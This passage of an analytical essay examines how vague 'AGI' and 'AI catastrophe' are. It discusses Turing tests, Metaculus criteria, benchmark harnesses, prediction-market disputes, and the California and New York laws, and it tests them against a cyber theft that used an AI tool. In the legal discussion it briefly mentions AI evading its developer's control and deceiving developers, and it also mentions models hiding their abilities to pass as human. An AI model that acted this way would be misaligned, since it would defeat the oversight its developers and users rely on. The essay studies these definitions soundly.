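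Turing proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too unclear to discuss. Anyone who accepted that replacement before 2025 and now says that passing proves nothing has changed her standard. But some critics rejected the test long before any machine passed it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made the lookup-table argument that Tim Maudlin has since used against claims of AGI. Someone who has agreed with Block since 1981 can discount GPT-4.5's pass without changing her standard.

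Many other people probably took conversation as a sign that a machine could do most of what people do. For them, the third step is decisive. Benjamin Todd thought that even the stronger models of early 2026 were poor at managing long tasks, and a judge has little chance to discover that in five minutes of chat. So the test was a poor sign for these people, and they can say so without contradicting themselves.

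People judging whether a machine has ordinary intelligence can't consistently demand much more of it than they ask of people. Scientific American says, with some irony, that a machine now has to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market. Hardly any adults could do all three, so anyone who requires them for ordinary intelligence has raised the standard, even if the Turing test was a poor test.

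Money seems an unlikely reason for rejecting the Turing test, although people may want to feel special, as Santoro and Monin suspected. Money is a more plausible motive for Altman's wording. According to jasmi.news, many people speculated that OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, because doing so would end Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. An easier definition is consistent with that incentive, but also with an honest attempt to describe what the company expected to build. The fifth step would count against Altman if he used the easier definition with Microsoft and the harder one with regulators.

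### Disagreement across contexts

If the boundary of "AGI" moves with the context, people in different contexts who seem to disagree about whether a system is an AGI may not really disagree. Suppose an investor impressed by recent progress calls GPT-6 Astra an AGI, and a hospital manager who wants to leave it in charge of a ward says it isn't one. Contextualists seem to have to say that both speakers are right and that neither is contradicting the other.

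Some contextualists answer by giving context a different role. On the indexical version of the theory, the same sentence expresses different claims in different contexts, as "I am tired" does when different people say it. On the non-indexical version, which Åkerman also describes, the claim stays the same and the context supplies the standard for judging it. The investor then accepts the same claim that the manager rejects, but their disagreement is weaker than it seems, because each may still be right by the standard of her own context.

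A better reply is that people who argue with each other usually have something to decide together. If the investor and the manager sat on the same hospital board, they would need a single standard for leaving a system in charge, and they could disagree about what it should be and whether Astra met it. If they never have to decide anything together, it seems right to say they don't disagree, because each could accept the other's statement once she knew what it was for.

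### Stanley's argument from grammar

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both the theory that a vague word's content changes along the series and Graff's version. His argument against the first relies on what happens when speakers leave out repeated words. "Hannah lives here and Bill does too" can only mean that they live in the same place, because "here" depends on context but the speaker says it only once. The same argument applies to someone who says, "If the first system isn't an AGI, then the second isn't either, and if the second isn't, then the third isn't, and if the third isn't, then the fourth isn't", and so on to the last. The speaker says "AGI" only once, so its content should stay fixed throughout. Yet each step is as tempting as when the word is repeated, so a shift in content can't explain why it is tempting.

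Raffman replies that vague words don't work like "here". Her example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard for "big" changes although the speaker says the word once. Elbourne (2019), in *Vagueness, contextualism, and ellipsis*, goes further and denies that context-dependent words always keep the same content. He imagines a motor-racing commentator who says that Jones is the current leader and then, when Smith overtakes, adds "now Smith is!" The commentator means that Smith leads at the later moment, though "current" first picked out the earlier one.

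These examples show that a standard can shift in the middle of a sentence, but not that it shifts between two nearly identical AI systems, where nothing as obvious as a flea or an overtaking car prompts the change. Stanley's argument therefore still has some force against contextualism as a solution to the sorites paradox.

This objection has little force against the claim that standards shift over years or between purposes. Graff describes a casting agent who turns an actor away because he isn't bald enough to play Yul Brynner, who had no hair at all. The next day she tells the same man that he is bald enough to play Mikhail Gorbachev. Epistemicists and supervaluationists can accept such shifts as easily as contextualists can, and the test for moved goalposts requires only that standards can shift in this way.

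### Holding people to old forecasts

Even if the meaning of "AGI" shifts with context, as contextualists say, we should judge a forecast by the standard that applied when the forecaster made it. If a debtor says on Monday "I will pay you back tomorrow", he owes the money on Tuesday. He can't say on Tuesday that "tomorrow" now means Wednesday, because Monday's context settled what he promised. Similarly, someone who said in 2020 that AGI would arrive by 2026 can't wait to see what happens and then choose whichever meaning makes her right.

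It is often hard to find out what that standard was, because few forecasters recorded how reliable or how broad an AGI had to be. The best evidence is what they wrote at the time, including any definition they cited, any system they said was not an AGI, and the effects they expected. For example, a forecaster who predicted in 2020 that AGI would put most office workers out of a job within a year of arriving can't easily claim success for a system that hasn't done so. If her writings fit several standards and the forecast comes true on only some of them, a fair judge should neither give her full credit nor call her wrong.

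Some forecasts are about the standard itself. In the same 1950 paper, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. His prediction could come true because machines improved or because people became less strict about the word "thinking".

A forecaster should therefore say whose standard applies, and at what date. Here are two forecasts that "AGI by 2030" could mean:

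- By the end of 2030, there will be a system that most AI researchers surveyed in December 2026 would have called an AGI if they had seen its results then.
- By the end of 2030, most AI researchers will say that AGI exists.

If researchers raise their standard in the meantime, the first forecast can come true while the second fails, and if they lower it, the reverse can happen. The first forecast is harder to check, because by 2030 nobody can ask the researchers of 2026 what they would have said. A forecaster who prefers it should write down their criteria now.

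## Writing criteria for AGI and finding the vagueness that remains

A forecaster can make the borderline zone of "AGI" much smaller by writing down her criteria, but she will find it hard to remove the zone completely, because the words in the criteria may themselves be vague, and so may any statement of where the zone begins.

### Where the borderline zone begins

In the simplified case based on the Remote Labor Index, the borderline zone runs from 30% to 80%. If those limits were exact, a system at 29.9% would clearly not be an AGI and one at 30.1% would be a borderline case. That is as hard to believe as a sharp cutoff for "AGI" itself, because 0.2 percentage points seems too little to make a clear case unclear. So there seem to be borderline cases of "borderline case".

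Philosophers use the word "definitely" to state the problem. A system is borderline if it is neither definitely an AGI nor definitely not one. But "definitely an AGI" seems vague too, so some systems are neither definitely definitely AGIs nor definitely not definitely AGIs, and the same question arises with each added "definitely". A contract that pays only for a system that is "definitely" an AGI therefore still leaves disputed cases, but among more capable systems.

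Delia Graff Fara argued in 2003 that this hierarchy causes trouble for anyone who thinks borderline statements are neither true nor false. Such a theorist explains the lack of a sharp boundary with gap principles. The first is that a definite AGI is never right next to a definite non-AGI in a finely graded series. The second replaces "an AGI" with "definitely an AGI", the third replaces it with "definitely definitely an AGI", and so on. The theorist also accepts a rule for inferring "definitely A" from A, because on this view only what is definitely so is true.

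Take a series of systems one point apart, from 20%, which is not an AGI, to 90%, which is.

1. The system at 20% is not an AGI so, by the rule, it is definitely not an AGI.
2. By the first gap principle, the system at 21% is not definitely an AGI.
3. By the rule, the system at 21% is definitely not definitely an AGI. By the second gap principle, the system at 22% is not definitely definitely an AGI.
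4. Each further point adds a "definitely". At 90%, the result is that the system is not definitely an AGI, with "definitely" repeated seventy times.
5. But the system at 90% is an AGI, and using the rule seventy times shows that it *is* definitely an AGI, with "definitely" repeated seventy times.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the theorist has to give up the rule or some of the gap principles. Many philosophers now reject the rule. Supervaluationists can drop it, but then they can no longer define a valid argument simply as one that never leads from true premises to an untrue conclusion. Epistemicists never needed the rule, because for them "definitely" means roughly "knowably", and a system can be an AGI without anyone being able to know it.

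Peter Pagin's *Tolerance and higher-order vagueness* (2017) treats "definitely" as an intensifier, a word that shifts another word's boundary along a scale. If "definitely" works like "very", the rule that lets us infer "definitely tall" from "tall" is wrong, since a tall man needn't be very tall.

Susanne Bobzien limits the hierarchy in another way. On her account, if it is unclear whether a system is an AGI, it is also unclear whether this is unclear, and so on at every level. The higher levels add no new zones because the same systems are unclear at each one. The rule fails here too, since it would make every borderline case a definite borderline case, and Bobzien thinks no borderline case is definite. If she is right, nobody can be sure that Claude Fable 5.2 is borderline. Odd as this sounds, it fits how people hesitate over such cases.

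All these views leave a drafter with the same practical problem. If her rules send "borderline cases" to a panel, people can dispute whether a case is borderline enough to send, so she also has to give somebody the authority to decide that.

### Metaculus's four tests

Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will devise, test and announce the first "weakly general" AI system. It replaces that vague phrase with four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass, and requires a single "unified" system to pass them all.

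In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 23 June 2028. Later that year, the question was still open, with about 1,800 forecasters, and the median had moved to 3 September 2027. The forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance of one after 1 November 2029. Some of that spread probably comes from uncertainty about what the rules require.

The first test requires the system to "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type" used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the finals had four judges, who each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes per round. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

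The post notes that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If the judges could only guess, it would have an 11/16 chance (about 69%) of fooling at least two of the four. So if "reliably" means winning nine contests in ten, a machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would fail. To win that often, it would have to persuade each judge about 68% of the time, and so seem human more often than the real people it was compared with. GPT-4.5, which judges took for the human 73% of the time, would win about 94% of such contests if it kept up that rate. But its conversations lasted five minutes, and it is unclear whether a five-minute test is "of the type".

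Metaculus's administrators have said they mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. This helps, although "reasonably" is vague too. The Loebner Prize can't supply an answer, because its organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. A separate Metaculus question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous".

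The second test requires a score of 90% on a "robust" version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. In a Winograd schema, the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The rules name one suitable set of problems, Winogrande, so this criterion is fairly exact. But they also allow a "comparable" set, and they leave open whether a set is still robust once its answers are in a model's training data.

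The third test is the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system must reach the 75th percentile of human students from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It may train on other problems if they are "arguably distinct" from SAT exams, and one could argue either way about a tutoring company's imitation papers. Whether a model trained on fewer than ten SAT exams is mostly a question of fact, but AI companies seldom publish what they train on. Rewording the rule won't fix this problem, which is ignorance rather than vagueness.

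The fourth test is to "learn" the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* and "explore" all 24 rooms, using only the screen and the standard controls, within "the equivalent of" 100 hours of play. A language model has probably read guides to the game, so it may know the route before it starts. People could disagree about whether that is cheating, since human players read guides too. It is also unclear how to count "the equivalent of" 100 hours. If fifty copies of a model each play for three hours and share their notes, they have played for 150 hours in total but only three hours each.

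"Unified" is the hardest word to make precise. Under the rules, the system should be able to do things such as explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game, and it should not be cobbled together from specialised parts. One forecaster, in *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous*, objects that someone could take an existing model such as GPT-5 and train it further on exactly these tasks. The same network would handle all of them, so the system would be unified in one good sense but much less general than the word suggests.

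GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. When Astra was allowed to run code during ARC Prize's test games, it wrote separate programs for navigating a maze, fighting guards and tracking patrols. If Astra wrote a program to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, the program would consist of specialised parts, but a general system would have written it.

### What forecasters dispute

Forecasters disagree about how much remains to be done. Blockchain News reports that Mollick wrote in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. The LessWrong post, from 2023, judged the Turing test the hardest of the four, because a judge can aim questions at any weakness she finds. Models have improved greatly since then, so the post is poor evidence about today's models. But Mollick and the post's author could agree about every conversation a model has had and still disagree about whether the model had passed a Loebner-type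 test.

Some forecasters think an ordinary commercial model would fail the test however capable it was. A judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise the model by its moralising refusal. Too much knowledge can also give a machine away. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the lesser bronze prize in 2018, remarked that giving an exact figure for the population of Norway wouldn't seem very humanlike. The question might therefore not resolve until somebody builds a system that hides its abilities, and a company with a highly general model may have no reason to build one.

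Others suspect that many forecasters are predicting when their own idea of AGI will arrive, rather than when these criteria will be met. If so, the median combines answers to several different questions, and making the criteria more precise would change little unless forecasters read them.

Metaculus also has a harder question about "general" AI. Its rules, reproduced in *When will the first general AI system*, allow a "yes" in three ways: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" wouldn't qualify, since it wasn't about these criteria. The vote is useful because it produces a result that people can look up, though it doesn't make "general" any more exact.

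### One benchmark and two scores

A drafter might try to avoid words like "reliably" by requiring an AI to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described earlier. ARC Prize ran Astra on these games with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

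| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra reaches 85% at every level of effort with the adapter and at none without it. The two figures that people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different levels of effort. This difference doesn't affect whether Astra meets a cutoff of 85%, but with the Standard harness, whether it meets a cutoff of 60% would depend on the level of effort.

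The rule fails because it doesn't specify what has to score 85%, even though the number itself isn't vague. "Decapitate" fails in a similar way for the man with two heads. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. But any developer can use the features the adapter relies on, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that ChatGPT already uses them. Turning them on raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

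Each harness suits a different purpose. An employer who wants to know what she can buy should care more about the score with the adapter, while someone comparing models needs to test them all under the same conditions. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A drafter can choose either harness but has to do so before the results are in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, described the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. For a fair comparison, they should have used Astra's score on the same harness, which was 62.7%.

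The percentage can mislead because it measures how efficiently a player acts compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A drafter who chose 85% because it sounded like a modest standard for a human-level machine would have set the threshold far above the average tester's score.

Published scores can also change. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's listed rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The outcome of a bet on whether the listed rate was below 3% would have depended on when the judge checked the announcement.

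### Asking a clairvoyant

Ronald Howard, who helped found decision analysis at Stanford, proposed a way to find such gaps before they cause an argument. His clarity test imagines a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, including the result of any measurement, but won't make judgements for anyone. A question passes if she could answer it at once. "Will AI reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2027?" fails because she would have to ask which harness and games count and whose figures to use.

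The drafter might then write, "At 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027, ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a score of at least 85.0% on the ARC-AGI-3 Semi-Private games with the Standard harness, at any level of reasoning effort." The clairvoyant could say whether this is true in almost any future. She might still hesitate if the website were down at that time, or if ARC Prize had rewritten the Standard harness and kept the name. The drafter can cover those cases too, but will not anticipate every such case.

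Theories of vagueness disagree about why a question fails the clairvoyant test. For epistemicists, the test is useful only if the clairvoyant knows ordinary facts, such as scores and dates, but is as ignorant as everyone else about the cutoffs of words. If she knew every fact, she would know the hidden cutoff for "AGI", and even "Will AGI arrive by 2030?" would pass.

According to supervaluationists, she can answer whenever every admissible precisification gives the same result, so whether she hesitates depends on what happens. If a system does all human work superbly in 2029, she can say that AGI arrived by 2030 without asking what "AGI" means. A question is certain to pass only if no possible future would leave it neither true nor false. Few questions meet that standard, so it is more sensible to test a question against the futures that have a real chance of happening.

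A degree theorist would let an assessor answer with a fraction, provided that the rules include a function for converting facts into degrees of truth. Contextualists expect the assessor to ask whose standard applies, and at what date.

Higher-order vagueness also affects the test, since it can be unclear whether the clairvoyant would need judgement or only common sense. The test is therefore better at exposing faults than at certifying that none remain. It also doesn't check whether a question is relevant to AGI. The leaderboard question is much clearer than "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2027?", but a "yes" would be weak evidence of AGI, as ARC Prize itself has warned. Metaculus's four tests are designed to capture more of AGI's generality, and most of their problems come from the wording meant to capture it.

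Questions can also pass the clairvoyant test too easily. A clairvoyant could answer "Will the panel vote yes?" by foreseeing the vote, even if the panel has no idea what it is voting on. But a forecaster has to predict the panel's judgement as well as the progress of AI.

### Which contracts people challenge

Prediction markets offer some evidence of where written rules fail. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studied contracts on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. When a contract ends, somebody proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless another person challenges it within a set period. Of the 529,408 contracts with a usable record, 1,634 (0.31%) had a proposed outcome challenged.

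The rate varied greatly with the source that the rules relied on.

| Source that decides the outcome | Contracts | Share challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed recorded on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

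The last rate comes from only 18 challenges, so it could easily be far off. In general, people challenged fewer outcomes when a source reported a number, and more when somebody had to interpret media coverage. But contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within fifteen minutes had an above-average challenge rate of 0.40%, even though they also depend on reported numbers.

These raw rates mix the effect of the source with the effect of the subject, so Mahrous and Di Pietro matched each challenged contract with up to four unchallenged ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Among the matched contracts, each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a challenge. If that rate holds across five grades, the odds are about 2.8 times as high.

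More surprisingly, contracts with any clause for edge cases, such as a postponement, a tie or a missing source, had 3.8 times the odds of a challenge. Among the contracts with such a clause, those that covered more contingencies had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the clauses are a sign that the subject is risky, and leaving them out would make challenges more likely.

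That explanation is plausible, but the study can't prove it, because nobody assigned clauses or reading levels to contracts at random. A messy subject may lead an author to write longer sentences and add more exceptions, and may also attract more challenges. Matching on topic removes only part of this effect. Mahrous and Di Pietro found a similar problem when they compared contracts about the same event. Vague wording appeared to increase trading enormously, but it was standard text on each event's main contract, which attracted the most money anyway. Among contracts with the same structure, the effect nearly vanished.

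A challenge is also an imperfect sign of vagueness. Someone may challenge a clear contract because the proposed outcome is wrong, and people have more reason to object when more money is at stake. The challenged contracts made up 0.31% of the sample but 8.6% of its trading volume. The findings also do not transfer straightforwardly to AGI, since most of these contracts were about sports or short-term prices, where the facts are known quickly and experts rarely argue about what a word means. It is still reasonable to prefer plain rules and a checkable source, because both take little effort and would be worth having even if they prevented no disputes.

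### A drafting checklist

1. Write down what the question is for. If the purpose is to learn when AI can replace office staff, a games benchmark is the wrong test, however exact its scores are.
2. Underline every word that could have a borderline case, including modest ones such as "reliably", "comparable" and "publicly". For each, describe a case that two careful readers might classify differently, and reword the rule until they would agree.
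3. Specify the system. Name the harness, the tools, the level of reasoning effort and the number of attempts, and state whether extra training for the test is allowed.
4. Specify the measurement. Name the version of the test, the set of problems and the success rate that counts as reliable. Find out what an average person scores, and what a perfect system would score by luck.
5. Name a source that reports the result directly, with a replacement in case it closes. Fix the date and time at which its figure counts, and whether later corrections matter.
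6. Check that somebody will be able to find out the answer. A limit on training data is of little use if the company won't disclose the data.
7. Run the rules on systems that already exist, and on a few imaginary ones near the line. If a chess program passes or a competent adult fails, change the criteria.
8. Ask someone who didn't write the rules to play the clairvoyant, and note every question she asks.
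9. Put the answers in short, plain sentences, and keep the clauses for the contingencies that are likely.
10. Name the person who decides whether a remaining case is borderline, and add a settlement rule for what happens if it is.

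## Writing a threshold for catastrophe

A threshold for catastrophe can use an exact number of deaths or dollars, which makes it look easier to write than a threshold for AGI. But the number doesn't settle which deaths to count or whether an AI caused them. Legislators and researchers have written several such thresholds, and the highest is millions of times the lowest.

### Four definitions

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A risk is catastrophic if it meets these conditions:

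1. A company could "materially contribute" to harm by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, and the risk of this is "foreseeable and material". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
2. The harm either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or costs owners more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
3. The harm arises from a single incident that involves a frontier model doing one of three things. It may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

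The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Nobody has to die to meet the threshold of "more than 50", since 51 serious injuries are enough. Even specialists can misreport such a definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the figure as "50 or more" and lists the three kinds of conduct as alternatives to the harm instead of additional requirements. Under that version, an unsupervised AI cyberattack would qualify even if it did no damage.

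New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that enforcement is delayed until 1 January 2027. The Assembly's text of the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, follows California's definition almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, however, a model that evades control counts only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the Assembly's text, those words belong to a separate clause about models that deceive their developers. Putting them in the definition of catastrophic risk would make it circular, because readers would already need to know what a catastrophic risk was to apply it.

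Both states began with a higher figure. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* gives New York's original figure as 100 or more. Legislators lowered the figure to 50 by choice, not because of any discovery about catastrophes, and either number would have worked.

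Researchers who study threats to humanity set the threshold much higher. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, estimated such threats. It defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. A reader who assumed California's definition would badly misunderstand both figures, because harm on that scale is far more likely.

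In their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage, but not if it killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. Between those bounds, they wrote, "the definition is vague", and they saw no need yet for an exact cutoff.

| Definition | People harmed | Money | Other limits | Lowest toll that clearly qualifies, compared with SB 53 |
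|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident and one of three kinds of AI conduct | 1 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10,000 deaths are too few, 10 million are enough | $10 billion is too little, $10 trillion is enough | Global scale | About 200,000 times |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A tenth of humanity killed, about 800 million people | None | Within five years | About 16 million times |

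If an unsupervised AI shut down a country's hospitals and 300 people died, the event would meet California's standard but not the other two. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That toll makes the pandemic a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, but it is about a fiftieth of the tournament's threshold.

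These definitions have different purposes, so they needn't agree. SB 53 mostly requires companies to write plans and report incidents, and a low threshold is reasonable for such light duties. A low threshold would be much less reasonable for a law that shut a company down. The tournament was about humanity's survival and long-term prospects, so an accident that injures 51 people is irrelevant to it.

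### What the number leaves open

A numerical threshold settles some disputes. If everyone agrees that an attack killed 38 people and injured nobody else, it falls below SB 53's casualty threshold. But people may disagree about whom to count. An attack that kills 49 people and leaves two with concussion meets the threshold only if concussion is a "serious injury", a term that the Act's list of definitions doesn't include.

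The time allowed for the deaths matters too. SB 53 doesn't set a limit, so a chemical leak that causes cancers over twenty years could fail to qualify at first and qualify later. The tournament's five-year limit avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a disaster kills 1.9% of the survivors every year. Ignoring births and other deaths, it would kill about 32% of humanity in twenty years, but never more than 9.2% in any five. The tournament's definition would therefore not count it as a catastrophe, although it would be worse than many events that would qualify.

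Indirect deaths are even harder to count. Suppose that hospitals in a region normally have 1,000 deaths in a month, and have 1,060 in the month when a cyberattack closes their emergency departments. The best estimate is that the attack killed 60 people. But with ordinary random variation in monthly deaths, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to 124, so no one could say with confidence whether the attack killed more than 50. This uncertainty is ignorance rather than vagueness, since each patient either would or wouldn't have survived the month without the attack. Vagueness arises when a patient who had a week to live dies three days early. Everybody can agree on those facts and still not know whether to include her in the death toll.

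"Single incident" is similarly vague. If a gang uses one model to attack 30 hospitals over six weeks, and two patients die at each, the attacks could count as one incident with 60 deaths or 30 incidents with two deaths each. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included the whole campaign. The final Act has only "single incident".

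The most important vague phrase is "materially contribute". Under a common test of causation, something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. That test is too strict when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If two gangs each independently put a fatal dose of poison in a reservoir, the deaths would have happened even if one gang had done nothing, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed. "Contribute" covers such cases, but it also covers very slight influences. "Materially" excludes the slightest of these but doesn't specify how much influence is enough.

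Suppose thieves have a 90% chance of success with an AI's help and an 80% chance without it, and that the help never turns a success into a failure. If they succeed, the chance that they needed the AI is (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.9, or about 11%. If their chance without it were 10%, that figure would rise to about 89%. The AI's contribution seems material in the second case and doubtful in the first. A court that knew these probabilities exactly would still have to decide where between 11% and 89% a material contribution begins.

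New York's original bill was narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A developer can contribute greatly to a very unlikely harm, for example by releasing a model that one buyer in a million uses to make a weapon. The original wording would probably have excluded that case, and the present wording may include it. The amended Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible, but this doesn't settle much, because several people can contribute materially to the same harm.

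### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of Binance's own AI tools during the theft. The loss is more than six times SB 53's figure, so whether the theft counts as a catastrophe depends on the rest of the definition.

The attack took five months. It began in June, when an engineer on the team that managed Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with (*Binance*, a Reuters report on the company's findings, published by The Jerusalem Post). Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a company that didn't exist. The interviewers asked him to download a coding test, which contained malware (Constantin,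 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

On 20 October the hackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script that emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. The thefts of other currencies went on for nearly four hours. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

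SB 53 covers the theft only if the software ran on a frontier model, and press accounts describe the software only as an internal AI tool. If it did run on one, and another company trained the model and supplied it to Binance, then supplying it counts as "deployment" under the Act. The question would then be what that company's deployment contributed to the theft. That company, not Binance, would have the duty to report.

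**More than $1 billion in lost property.** The theft easily meets this condition. The Act's definition of property includes intangible property, which should cover cryptocurrency. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, but even if the owners recover all of that, about $3.45 billion would still be missing. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover all the losses, which would shift them to Binance without reducing the total.

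**Foreseeable and material risk.** Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that few people had asked what hackers could do with the AI tools that companies themselves use, and that this was the first large incident to raise the question publicly. That is some evidence that the risk was hard to foresee. But a developer could foresee that intruders might misuse a tool with access to a company's systems without foreseeing a theft of this size. The Act leaves open how specific the foresight must be.

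**Material contribution.** Segal thinks the victim's AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The rest was a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model". Most of the attack was therefore conventional, but the AI's part may still have been material. The hackers used the tool to reach two computers, and they launched the theft from one of them with credentials stolen from the other. The tool's contribution was material if they couldn't have reached those computers without it, and probably immaterial if it only saved them ten minutes. Records of what the tool did on 20 October could show which is true, but if it saved two weeks, people might still disagree about whether that was material.

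**A single incident.** The withdrawals on 29 October look like one incident, and the whole loss arose from them. But the AI tool's known role came nine days earlier, on 20 October. A broader description of the incident would include that day's events, and perhaps everything since June. This starts to look like the "scheme, or course of conduct" that was in the earlier draft but not the final Act. A lawyer for the developer would argue that the legislature removed those words deliberately.

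**What the model did.** The theft had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, which leaves unsupervised crime and escape from control. The obvious reading is that the tool had meaningful human supervision, because criminals directed the attack. But the Act doesn't specify whose supervision counts, and Binance presumably wasn't supervising the hackers' use of its tool. If only the rightful operator's supervision counts, the events of 20 October might qualify as an unsupervised cyberattack. This reading seems strained, because the clause is about AI that acts on its own. It would be more plausible if the hackers had given the tool one general instruction and left it to find a way into the other computers.

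"Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" doesn't fit well either. A stolen car is out of its owner's control, but it hasn't evaded him. Similarly, a tool that obeys an intruder hasn't evaded its developer or user.

On the published facts, the theft probably doesn't meet SB 53's definition, mainly because people seem to have directed the AI. If so, nobody has to decide how much contribution is "material", because an event must meet every condition in the definition. A supervaluationist would say that the theft fails the definition on every acceptable way of making "material" exact. A judge can therefore save effort by starting with the condition that a case most clearly fails. The theft would also fall short of Bostrom and Ćirković's standard, which excludes losses of $10 billion, and of the tournament's definition, which counts only deaths.

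SB 53 was not written to cover events like this theft, but the theft may still have been important, and people may still be right to call it a financial catastrophe.

### One death below the line

Suppose an unsupervised AI carries out a cyberattack that kills exactly 50 people and seriously injures nobody else. The number of casualties is one short of the legal minimum. All four accounts of vagueness are consistent with that, because the Act sets a numerical threshold for its own term. They differ only about whether the attack was a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

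An epistemicist thinks that "catastrophe" has a hidden cutoff but has no reason to expect it between 50 deaths and 51. A supervaluationist thinks a cutoff of 51 deaths is at best one of many acceptable cutoffs. A degree theorist thinks 50 deaths and 51 are catastrophes to almost exactly the same degree, on either of the curves described earlier. A contextualist adds that anyone comparing the two tolls side by side is in a context where the boundary isn't between them.

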